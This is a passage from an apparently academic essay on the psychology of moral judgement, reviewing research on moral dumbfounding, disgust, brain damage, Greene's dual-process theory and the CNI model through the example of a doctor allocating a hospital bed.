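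Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the interview had discouraged people from giving the reasons they had. They asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claims that their relationship would not suffer and that nobody would suffer any bad consequences averaged only 25 and 20. The team then interviewed 28 other students in much the original way. None of the 21 who disapproved changed their minds, and 15 of them accepted the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that the story would end without harm. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt obliged to answer as if no harm had occurred.

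In a third study, the team looked for people who had no reason to disapprove, because they believed that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm without harm is acceptable. Only 14 of 53 students qualified. Four of the 14 had disapproved anyway, and after further interviews only one still disapproved in the stubborn, puzzled way that defines dumbfounding. Students who doubted that the story ended well were much more likely to disapprove. Once the researchers controlled for this doubt, students' disgust no longer predicted their verdicts.

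McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) that people can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. For example, a man says he can't be bothered to go for a swim. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he answers "exactly", even though the crowd was not why he declined. The team found a similar pattern in their largest study, an online survey of 502 people. Of the 125 who said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, 66 also endorsed one of Royzman's two reasons for condemning them. Endorsing a reason is therefore poor evidence that a person's judgement was based on it.

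In that survey, 88 people chose the answer that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. McHugh and colleagues then excluded anyone who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it unprompted. People whose reason was harm were excluded only if they also applied it consistently, by condemning boxing and contact sports. This left 345 people, of whom 69 (20%) were dumbfounded. The test about sport seems too strict, since someone may accept the risk of a broken nose in rugby and still object to putting a family at risk. But even by Royzman's criteria, 9 of the 84 people who remained were dumbfounded. Moral dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but it affects a minority.

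Moral dumbfounding also occurs outside Western countries. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented four stories to 42 students in China and 181 people of Indian nationality, and about half of each group were dumbfounded by at least one. In the Indian group, 18% were dumbfounded by a story about incest and 26% by one about a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. This is hard to explain if disgust causes dumbfounding. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to habitually class certain acts as wrong, and have no reasons ready if they have seldom had to discuss those acts.

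### Four claims about emotion

If habit can produce a judgement without reasons, dumbfounding cannot show that emotion produced it. It helps to separate four claims, each of which could be true of the doctor's unease about leaving the woman on the ward:

- Emotion accompanies moral judgement. She feels uneasy and thinks it wrong to leave the woman, but would have thought so without the unease.
- Emotion causes moral judgement. She thinks it wrong because she feels uneasy.
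- Emotion amplifies moral judgement. She would think it wrong anyway, and the unease makes it seem worse.
- People need emotion to learn morality. She might now judge quite calmly, but only because she once had feelings that taught her to care about other people's suffering.

The first claim has ample support. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) found that across 40 scenarios, acts that seemed more immoral were associated with stronger negative emotions, especially anger. With anger held constant, the correlation between disgust and perceived immorality was weak (0.22). They suspect people often say "disgusting" when they mean they are angry, or when they are reacting to blood and other bodily matter in the story.

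Such correlations do not show whether the feeling or the judgement comes first. In a pilot test for *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, people read pairs of stories with the same disgusting content and found it more disgusting when a character was responsible for it. Judging a character responsible apparently strengthened their disgust.

### Patients with brain damage

Better evidence that emotion causes some moral judgements comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that people need for normal emotions, particularly social ones. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. In the hardest dilemmas, someone can save several people only by killing one,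 for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a trolley. The patients approved of the killing unusually often. Psychologists call such judgements, which favour the best overall outcome, utilitarian. They call judgements that follow a norm or duty even at a cost deontological.

According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, these patients typically answer as other people do unless the dilemma involves personally doing someone serious bodily harm. In those dilemmas, they also decide faster than other people and show smaller changes in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal. This fits Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that people usually refuse to push the man because of a quick emotional response.

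Two other findings support this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that the stronger healthy people's skin response to such a dilemma, the less willing they are to endorse the harm. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and they showed more arousal.

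In all these patients the damage came before the judgement, so the judgement cannot have caused the difference. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does more than generate feelings. The review also reports that patients with damage there neglect people's intentions, judging accidents and failed attempts at harm mainly by their outcomes. Perhaps these patients have trouble considering anything beyond what is in front of them, and weak emotion is only part of the explanation.

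Another difficulty comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. The tasks differ, because the game was played for real money, whereas in the dilemmas the patients only judged what someone ought to do. Still, "less emotion" is too simple a description of what the patients have lost.

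Six patients is also a very small sample, but other teams have since found the same pattern in more patients, including people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists these groups and suggests that they have less empathy, so harming someone in person seems less awful to them. If so, a patient who approves of pushing the man does not necessarily care more than other people do about the five people on the track.

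Emotion is very probably one reason most people refuse to kill one person with their own hands to save several. It would be a mistake to extend this to every moral decision. A doctor who allocates a bed, for example, does not attack anyone, and the evidence suggests that patients with this damage might judge her choice much as other people would.

### Aversion to harmless acts

Fiery Cushman and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt. Even so, their small blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more when they performed these acts than when they watched them or made equally strenuous movements that did not look violent. In another part of the research, people with stronger reactions of this kind were less willing to endorse harm in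 moral dilemmas.

Some of the aversion seems to be to the act itself, because concern for a victim alone should have made watching about as unpleasant as doing. The 2025 study *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* attributes such reactions to "model-free" learning, in which people come to attach a negative value to an action that has repeatedly led to bad results. That value persists even when they know the action will do no harm this time.

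The finding only partly supports the causal claim. Somebody who shudders while firing a fake gun doesn't conclude that firing it is wrong, so a person can have the feeling without making the judgement. The feeling is also a poor guide when familiar signs of harm are missing. Through experience with patients' bodies, the doctor may have learned to recoil from causing pain, but she hasn't learned to feel that way about accepting a ranking on a screen.

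### Stray feelings

The amplification claim led to a different kind of experiment. *Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* states the hypothesis that disgust makes wrong things seem even more wrong. To test it, researchers typically induce disgust with something unrelated to the case, such as a foul smell or a bitter drink, and then ask people to judge stories. Psychologists call such feelings incidental, as with irritation left over from a quarrel in the car park. They call feelings that arise from the case integral, as with the doctor's distress at the woman's breathing.

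Several early studies found that incidental disgust made moral judgements harsher, but later analysis found little or no effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in 2015 and found a very small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to about zero. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* cites this result as one reason to doubt that the effect exists.

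In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported that a bitter drink led to harsher moral judgements in a study of 57 students. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues combined eleven repetitions of the experiment, with 1,137 participants in total, and found little or no support for the claim.

Even when an unpleasant experience changes people's moral judgements, disgust may not be the cause. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely, particularly when the offence was moderate. In a second experiment, the imitation vomit led to harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, and the ice water did the opposite. Any special effect of disgust may be limited to offences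 against purity.

The failed replications concern incidental disgust, which has a source unrelated to the case being judged, so they do not show that feelings have no influence on moral judgement. The patients with brain damage were judging cases that would themselves normally arouse strong feelings. The difference matters for an overseer because distress at a patient's condition can draw attention to a reason for helping her, while a bad smell in the corridor has no bearing on the decision. The evidence now gives less reason to worry that incidental disgust will distort a decision.

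### Learning what is wrong

People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood grew up with normal emotions, so their ordinary answers to most moral questions may rest on what they learned before the injury. Researchers can test this possibility by studying patients injured early in life. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reviews evidence that damage before adulthood can lead to indifference to the future results of one's decisions and to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had such injuries before they were 16 months old. Unlike most people injured as adults, both also reasoned poorly about moral problems.

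This is probably the best support for the claim that people need emotion to learn morality, although it comes from very few patients. Early damage may also stop children from learning through punishment and reward in general, so their moral failings could be part of a wider problem. If the claim is right, even a person who applies a rule calmly may depend on feelings she had long ago. A doctor who feels nothing because she is exhausted is in a very different position from someone who never learned to care.

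### Guilt, empathy and one's own choices

In most of these experiments, participants judge what somebody did or should do, and people may act differently when the choice is theirs. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, participants faced sacrificial dilemmas using a device that let them feel the force of their actions, and later in virtual reality with a device that felt like a human body. They sacrificed one person to save others more often in the simulation than people endorsed doing so in conventional tests. One suggestion is that seeing the people who are about to die makes their deaths weigh more heavily. Nobody was in real danger, so people might act differently again in an actual emergency.

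Empathy, which includes understanding what others feel and being concerned for them, can influence moral judgements as well as choices. It seems to restrain people from doing harm themselves. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* reports that people with dementia who had less empathic concern were less averse to harming others, but no less averse to harm to themselves. Their aversion to harming others had no clear relation to executive functioning, the abilities used in planning and self-control. These are correlations in a small group, but they suggest that reluctance to hurt people depends on more than general mental ability.

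Anticipated guilt is the guilt a person expects to feel if she does, or fails to do, something. Unlike empathy, it concerns her own conduct. A colleague who hears about the allocation may blame the doctor or pity the woman, but he anticipates no guilt because the decision is not his. Anticipated guilt also differs from felt responsibility, since the doctor may feel fully responsible for the allocation but expect no guilt because she is confident that she chose well.

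Economists have modelled anticipated guilt as a cost of letting someone down. Suppose one player in a game entrusts money to another, who now holds £40 and believes that the first player expects £20 back. If she returns r pounds, up to 20, she keeps 40 − r and falls short of the expectation by 20 − r. With g for the weight she gives to guilt, the choice is worth

(40 − r) − g(20 − r)

to her. Each extra pound she returns costs her £1 and spares her guilt worth g pounds. She therefore returns the full £20 if g is greater than 1, and nothing if it is less than 1.

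Luke Chang and colleagues found in 2011 that people in a similar game tended to return about as much as they thought the other player expected. The model predicts this, but generous people may also assume that others expect generosity. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues had addressed this problem in 2010 by telling participants what their partners really expected, and found almost no relation between these expectations and what the participants gave. So people may well act to avoid guilt, but fear of disappointing someone's expectations is at best part of that motive.

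Anticipated guilt could lead the doctor to act on a doubt. If she imagines learning next week that the record was wrong, she may telephone the woman's daughter now. The same feeling could also mislead her into allowing whichever death she would find easier to live with, perhaps because she has sat with one patient and not the other. It can only influence her if she sees the allocation as something she is about to do, rather than something the hospital's system has already settled.

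## What reasoning contributes, and how the two combine

Emotion helps to explain why most people refuse to kill one person to save several, but some people approve of doing so, and more approve when the killing is less direct. Greene's dual-process theory is meant to explain both the refusals and the approvals. According to the theory, quick emotional responses favour rule-based judgements and slower reasoning favours consequence-based ones. The theory has shaped research on moral judgement since 2001, although much of the later evidence goes against it.

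### The switch and the footbridge

Greene started from two imaginary cases that philosophers had long discussed. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but people approve more readily of flipping the switch than of pushing the stranger. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) cites a study that found this difference in all 45 countries it covered.

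Greene wanted to know what causes the difference, rather than what could justify it, as philosophers had asked. He proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic feeling that the act is wrong. People can reason that one death is better than five, which favours pushing, but the feeling usually prevails. Flipping a switch arouses little or no such feeling, so more people follow their reasoning. If this is right, people who approve of pushing have overridden their first response. They should take longer to answer than people who disapprove, and people should be less likely to approve when they are distracted or hurried.

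### Brain scans, distractions and deadlines

In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas that the team classed as "personal", like the footbridge case, or "impersonal", like the switch case. As Quinlan and Cohen (2025) recount in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, areas that researchers then associated with emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active during personal dilemmas, while areas associated with working memory, which holds information in mind during thinking, were more active during impersonal ones. Participants also took much longer to answer when they judged a personal harm "appropriate".

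These results fit the theory but support it only weakly. Quinlan and Cohen point out that the scans compared two kinds of dilemma, not people who approved of an act with people who rejected it. Greene's team made that comparison in 2004. Approval was associated with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which they linked to abstract reasoning, but also with more activity in an area they had linked to emotion. Most of these areas have several functions, so researchers cannot tell from activity in one of them which process produced a judgement.

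Experiments that interfere with reasoning are a better test. In 2008, Greene's team had students judge dilemmas while monitoring a stream of digits, which slowed their consequence-based judgements. Other teams have had mixed results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, neither time pressure nor a distracting task had a significant effect. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) even reports the opposite of the expected effect, with distracted participants making more consequence-based choices than others in dilemmas about taking action.

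*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 published studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies hindered reasoning, for instance by making people memorise a pattern of dots, keeping them awake all night or setting a deadline. Others encouraged it by telling people to think carefully or making them wait before answering. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was not statistically significant overall or in personal dilemmas, which many researchers consider the best test of the theory. Many of the studies did not check whether their method had changed how much people reasoned, so a real effect could have gone undetected, though any such effect is probably small.

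Other evidence supports Greene's side. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, found that people who reason well about non-moral problems tend to give more consequence-based answers. However, this difference between people does not show that anyone reached a particular answer by reasoning.

### Two answers to the same dilemma

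Bence Bago and Wim De Neys took a more direct approach in 2019 by asking people to answer each dilemma twice. Participants first had to answer against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little opportunity to reason. They then answered again and could take their time. Most people who ended with a consequence-based answer had also given one the first time. If Greene were right, they should usually have started with a rule-based answer and corrected it.

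Michał Białek and De Neys reported in 2017 that people who give the rule-based answer are still intuitively sensitive to the consequences they decide against. It seems that a dilemma can produce two competing intuitions, one about the act and one about the lives at stake, and that people often follow the stronger one.

Anyone can see at a glance that five deaths are worse than one, so these experiments do not show that reasoning is unnecessary for consequence-based judgement in general. The duty doctor has a harder problem, because she has to compare four probabilities to see whose chance of survival the bed would raise more, and she could hardly do that while memorising dots.

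*Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) connects the moral theory with older research on reasoning errors. Early dual-process theorists assumed that people need to deliberate to apply the principles of logic and mathematics that lead to a correct answer. De Neys regards it as a fallacy to conclude from this that whatever answer people reach by deliberating is correct. Even if consequence-based judgements did take more thought, this would not make them morally better.

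### Content and process

In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), the philosopher Guy Kahane separates Greene's claim that automatic processes generate rule-based judgements from his claim that controlled reasoning generates consequence-based ones. Evidence for one claim need not support the other. The findings from patients with brain damage, for example, support the first claim but do not show that healthy people who approve of pushing the stranger reach that judgement by reasoning.

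Kahane also argues that the trolley dilemmas confound the content of a judgement with the process behind it. In the footbridge dilemma, the rule-based answer is also the intuitive one. If approving of the push takes effort, that may be only because it is counterintuitive, and a counterintuitive rule-based answer might take just as much effort. For example, most people feel at once that they should lie to a murderer who asks where their friend is hiding. Someone who concludes that lying is wrong even here has reached a rule-based judgement by overriding her intuition.

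Kahane and his co-workers (2012) looked for this pattern in the brain. Counterintuitive judgements, whether rule-based or consequence-based, were more difficult and came with more activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex. Differences in brain activity depended largely on whether a judgement was intuitive, rather than on whether it was rule-based or consequence-based. The team took the cingulate activity to suggest emotional conflict. This inference from a brain area to a mental process is as uncertain as Greene's. But their main finding does not depend on that inference, and it fits poorly with a theory that gives each kind of judgement its own neural system.

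### The CNI model

Another problem with trolley dilemmas is that the same answer can express different attitudes. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or very little about the stranger. Someone who disapproves may be following a rule against killing, or may just prefer not to intervene. Gawronski and Ng suggest a variant that separates the two reasons for disapproving. The stranger is already falling off the bridge, his body will stop the trolley, and you could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice him would grab it, while someone who prefers not to intervene would let him fall.

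The CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses such variants to estimate three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- C is sensitivity to consequences for the greater good.
- N is sensitivity to moral norms about harming and helping.
- I is a general preference for inaction. Above 0.5, a person tends not to act, and below 0.5 she tends to act.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better overall consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, she does what the norm says. If neither consequences nor the norm settles her answer, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The probability that she reaches the last step and acts is therefore

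r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

To estimate the three quantities, researchers need dilemmas in which a norm either forbids or requires the act, and the act's benefits are either greater or smaller than its harms. In one set, the participant imagines being a hospital director in a developing country. A foreign student has a contagious virus and a chronic immune deficiency. The last column of the table gives the results for someone with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, so r = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

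| Norm | Benefits against costs | The act | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Greater | Give the student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and old people | C + r | 0.51 |
| Forbids the act | Smaller | Give her the same drug, when the virus causes only severe stomach cramps in others | r | 0.21 |
| Requires the act | Greater | Send her home for treatment that will save her, at the risk of spreading a virus that causes cramps | C + (1 − C)N + r | 0.79 |
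| Requires the act | Smaller | Send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus | (1 − C)N + r | 0.49 |

Researchers observe how often people act, then work backwards to C, N and I. Here C is 0.51 − 0.21 = 0.30. The gap between 0.49 and 0.21 is (1 − C)N, so N is 0.28 ÷ 0.7 = 0.40. Then r gives I = 0.5. Real answers never fit exactly, so researchers choose the values whose predictions come closest to all four observed frequencies.

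An ordinary trolley study uses only the kind of dilemma in the first row. Someone with C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.49 would also act 51% of the time there, even though neither lives nor norms affect her choices. She would act 51% of the time in the other three rows as well, so fitting the model to all four rows can distinguish her from the person in the example.

Earlier studies found that people with more psychopathic traits are more likely than others to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies and found that these people are much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15), which suggests that their approval doesn't come from more concern for the greater good.

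The pooled studies only partly fit Greene's theory. People who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to consequences (0.08), as he would expect, but also slightly more sensitive to norms (0.12), which his theory does not explain. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked some participants to think about reasons for their choices, which made them more sensitive to norms regardless of how long they took to answer. Reasoning about a dilemma can evidently include considering what one owes to the people involved, as well as counting lives.

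Two other results are relevant to the doctor, who must decide without knowing the outcome. When researchers asked people what they would do, rather than what was acceptable, people were less sensitive to norms and more inclined to do nothing. When a scenario said outcomes "might" rather than "will" occur, people were less sensitive to consequences.

### What the model cannot show

The model describes patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them. Someone with a high C may have calculated costs and benefits, but she may instead have felt strongly for the people in danger or asked herself what someone she admires would do. Greene's theory is about processes, so the model does not strictly contradict it, although findings made with the model can count against the theory.

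It also cannot show whether consequences or norms matter more to a person, because the order of the steps is arbitrary. If the norm came first in the example, the same four frequencies would give N = 0.28 and C = 0.42, with I still at 0.5. Consequences would then seem to matter more than norms, even though people's answers had not changed. Comparisons between groups are safer. When researchers reanalysed the data from the original CNI paper with the norm first, all its results held.

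Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin object that participants often disagree with researchers about which act has the better consequences or which norm applies. Gawronski and Ng reply that the model measures how answers change when the written scenario changes, whatever participants think about it. Their reply defends the calculation, but "sensitivity to norms" then somewhat overstates what it measures. Quinlan and Cohen add that the model does not account for participants' mistakes. If someone tries to save the most lives but misreads the numbers, the model counts her answer as insensitivity to consequences.

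The measure of I is particularly unreliable for judging individuals. When people retook the test a month later, their two I scores correlated at only 0.41, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. The dilemmas are also all about harm and care, so they would not capture a doctor's belief that fairness entitles the woman to the bed because she has waited longer.

### Compromises between moral goods

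CNI dilemmas, like trolley dilemmas, offer only two options, but in real life people can often partly satisfy two conflicting values. A doctor cannot divide one bed between two patients, but a hospital that sets the rules for twenty beds can decide how much to favour those who would benefit most over those who have waited longest.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave people a dilemma that allows such compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If A kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose to kill fewer civilians, and every four killed will save about six soldiers. A total of 1,745 American adults judged 21 versions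 with different numbers, once assuming that the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, and once assuming that the civilians had supported it or that the soldiers had volunteered.

Most participants (71%) chose a compromise at least once. They also responded sensibly to the details. They wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and a smaller share when the soldiers had volunteered. The team summarised the average answers with a formula for how right an outcome seems. With one of its parameters rounded to 2, it is

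rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c and s are the millions of civilians and soldiers who survive, and α is the weight given to civilians. The estimate of α was 0.61 when neither group had chosen the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported it. With α = 0.61, sparing all 4 million civilians scores 1.56 and saving all 6 million soldiers scores 1.53. Sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers scores 2.19. The compromise wins because the square roots make the first million lives in either group count for more than the last. This describes an average, and about a fifth of the participants gave the same extreme answer every time.

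The compromises were also highly consistent. Someone who chooses outcome A when B is available should not choose B in a different version where A is still available. When neither group had chosen the war, 59% of the people who compromised never contradicted themselves, even indirectly. Simulated participants who answered at random contradicted themselves a median of 61 times. To be this consistent by deliberate reasoning, a person might have to keep track of 435 comparisons. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people weigh moral goods against each other quickly and unconsciously, and experience the result as an intuition.

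This counts against one version of the dual-process theory. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that the feeling against harming someone works like an alarm, making an absolute demand that people cannot weigh against other values. If so, people would choose only extremes. Greene answered that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded that no version of the theory explains why the compromises are so consistent.

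They are right that the alarm alone cannot explain people's answers, but consistency is weaker evidence of unconscious weighing than they suggest. Someone who always chose the midpoint between the two extremes would also be consistent. That rule can account for only some of the answers, though, because people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. The preference for compromise seems robust, since in *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found it again among military cadets.

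### Reasoning that changes minds

Most of these experiments give people a little more or less time to think about a single case. Outside the laboratory, people often reason about morality by comparing cases. Someone notices that she has judged two similar cases differently and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she finds none, she revises one of her judgements. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. Suppose the doctor gave a bed last month to the patient it would help most, and tonight is inclined to give one to the man because he has the better chance of surviving. Comparing the two cases might show her that she is applying a different standard for no reason.

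Intuition may produce the judgment on each case, while reasoning detects conflicts between those judgments. Guzmán and colleagues measured a different kind of consistency, which participants apparently achieved without comparing their own answers.

Consistency alone does not determine which judgement should change. A person who approves of flipping the switch but not of pushing the stranger could come to accept both acts or reject both. Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affects people's judgements, even those of professional philosophers. People who consider the footbridge first are less willing to flip the switch afterwards. They seem to be trying to stay consistent with whichever judgement they made first.

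Other people can point out inconsistencies that we miss, and Haidt thought reasoning had most of its influence through conversation. There is little experimental evidence on how argument affects answers to these dilemmas. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students in Japan to judge the standard trolley dilemma quickly, then after deliberation, and then after a group discussion. The share of consequence-based answers fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%, the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. The students may have changed their answers because of good arguments, or because they wanted to agree with the group. Repetition may also have had an effect, since the same students answered each time.

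### Where researchers stand

Greene has given up part of the theory and now accepts that neither kind of judgement is reliably faster, but he still holds that the two kinds come from different systems. One system attaches value directly to acts, such as pushing someone, and the other works out what an act will lead to. His best evidence is that ventromedial prefrontal damage and hippocampal damage shift patients' judgements in opposite directions.

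Quinlan and Cohen, writing in December 2025, reject the theory entirely. They argue that its supporters infer how people reasoned from the answers they gave, which makes sense only if people use just two kinds of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and neither ever goes wrong. If half of a group would divert the trolley, perhaps that half counted lives and the rest followed a rule, but perhaps they all guessed, or all tried to count lives and half made a mistake. Quinlan and Cohen conclude that the theory cannot be falsified. This seems too strong, because the theory did make predictions about speed and distraction, and these have mostly failed. They are more convincing when they say that its defenders can always explain a failure by claiming that a dilemma did not arouse enough emotion.

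At the start of 2026, researchers had not agreed on a replacement for the theory. Gawronski and Ng, who consider it incomplete at best, offer only tentative ideas about what produces each of the three patterns in their model. Guzmán and colleagues have a more definite proposal, but they have tested it mainly on one dilemma about war. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether feeling and reasoning belong to separate systems, and much less about whether both contribute. On the present evidence, more time to think would not reliably lead the doctor to favour the patient who would benefit most. It might equally lead her to take more seriously what she owes the patient who has waited longest.

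## Whether a judgement driven by feeling can be under a person's control

Guidance control requires an act to come from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. If people usually judge by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, as in Haidt's social intuitionist model, much ordinary moral judgement may not meet this requirement. The duty doctor would then have had little control over the allocation even before the hospital bought any software. As an argument, the worry runs:

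1. People are responsible for acting on a moral judgement only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons.
2. Most moral judgements come from quick feelings.
3. People usually find the reasons they give for these judgements afterwards.
4. Therefore most moral judgements do not come from a process that responds to reasons.
5. Therefore people mostly lack the control that responsibility requires, with or without a machine.

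The fourth line follows only on the unstated assumption that quick feelings do not respond to reasons. A driver who brakes for a child acts before she can say why, yet she does so for an excellent reason. Most of the dispute is about this assumption, although the stated premises are also weaker than they look.

### Quick feelings and late reasons

The evidence that most moral judgements come from quick feelings looks weaker now than it did twenty years ago. Moral dumbfounding affects a minority of people, and disgust from an unrelated source seems to have almost no effect on moral judgements. Response times in Greene's 2001 study had suggested that people who approve of pushing the stranger slowly reason past a first feeling, but Berker explained in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that this finding depended on a mistake in averaging. The study compared the average time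 of all "appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas with that of all "inappropriate" ones. Some of the cases were hardly dilemmas, such as whether an architect may push a hated boss off a building, and almost everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers.

Suppose, as a made-up example of the problem, that twenty people answer an easy case in 3 seconds each, and nineteen say no. They then answer a hard case in 7 seconds each and split evenly. Across both cases, the "no" answers average 4.4 seconds and the "yes" answers 6.6, even though the two answers took equally long within each case. When Greene's team later left out cases like the architect's, they found no reliable difference in time between the two answers.

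A quick feeling need not determine a person's judgement. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, distinguishes having an intuition from relying on it. Someone who can't help feeling horror at the thought of pushing a man off a bridge can still make a judgement that goes against that feeling.

The claim that people find reasons for their judgements afterwards also proves less than it seems to. Cordelia Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* draws on research into stereotypes. People who sincerely want to avoid prejudice can stop an automatic stereotype from affecting their judgement, and with practice the correction can become automatic too. Similarly, a doctor may have decided years ago, after much thought, that age alone should not count against a patient. If she now feels uneasy the moment someone passes over a woman of 70, her reasoning came years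 before the feeling.

Haidt's defenders can answer that the decision years ago may itself have been an intuition for which she found reasons later. They may be right, but if control required reasoning to be free of intuition from the start, nobody would control any of their beliefs. Guidance control instead depends on whether the process would have led to a different conclusion had the reasons been different.

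Kennett and Fine argue in *Will the Real Moral Judgment Please Stand Up?* that a response is not a real moral judgement unless the person can shape and endorse it on reflection. They think the psychological evidence is consistent with people having this capacity, because deliberate thought limits how far intuitions develop and affect what people do. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, agrees with Haidt and Greene that emotions are crucial to moral agency and that the tradition of Kant and Kohlberg overemphasised reasoning from principles. But she objects that they treat emotions as automatic and barely open to self-regulation.

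Being able to reflect may not be enough for guidance control, though, if the doctor never does so on a night shift. Her control over her judgement on that shift then depends on whether the feeling itself responds to reasons.

### The case for distrusting moral feelings

*Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), by the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, argues from evolution that many moral feelings respond to the wrong things. For most of human history, people could be violent only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed immediate emotional reactions to these acts but had no chance to develop one to throwing a railway switch. This would explain why pushing the stranger feels worse than diverting the trolley, but it gives no reason to think that pushing is worse. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only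 in the last two hundred years. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it explains a belief in a way that removes the grounds for holding it.

Singer makes an exception for the thought that five deaths are worse than one. He argues that evolution gave people no general love of strangers, so this thought probably isn't an evolved reaction, and he calls it something like a "rational intuition". The exception is hard to defend because he also distrusts intuitions about abortion and euthanasia that people may hold only because they grew up in a Christian culture, and they learned from that same culture that every person's life matters equally.

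Berker examines several ways of using Greene's findings to argue against rule-based judgements. The argument that feelings are bad guides and reasoning is a good one assumes what it needs to prove. Another argument treats feelings as unreliable shortcuts, as they are in puzzles about probability, but psychologists can identify errors in those puzzles because they know the right answers, and there is no agreed right answer to the footbridge case. Nor does an evolutionary origin discredit feelings in particular, since people's ability to do mathematics also has one.

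He considers a better argument, which both Singer and Greene make:

- The feelings behind rule-based judgements respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal".
- It is morally irrelevant whether a harm is up close and personal.
- So these feelings respond to something irrelevant, and people should not trust the judgements that result.

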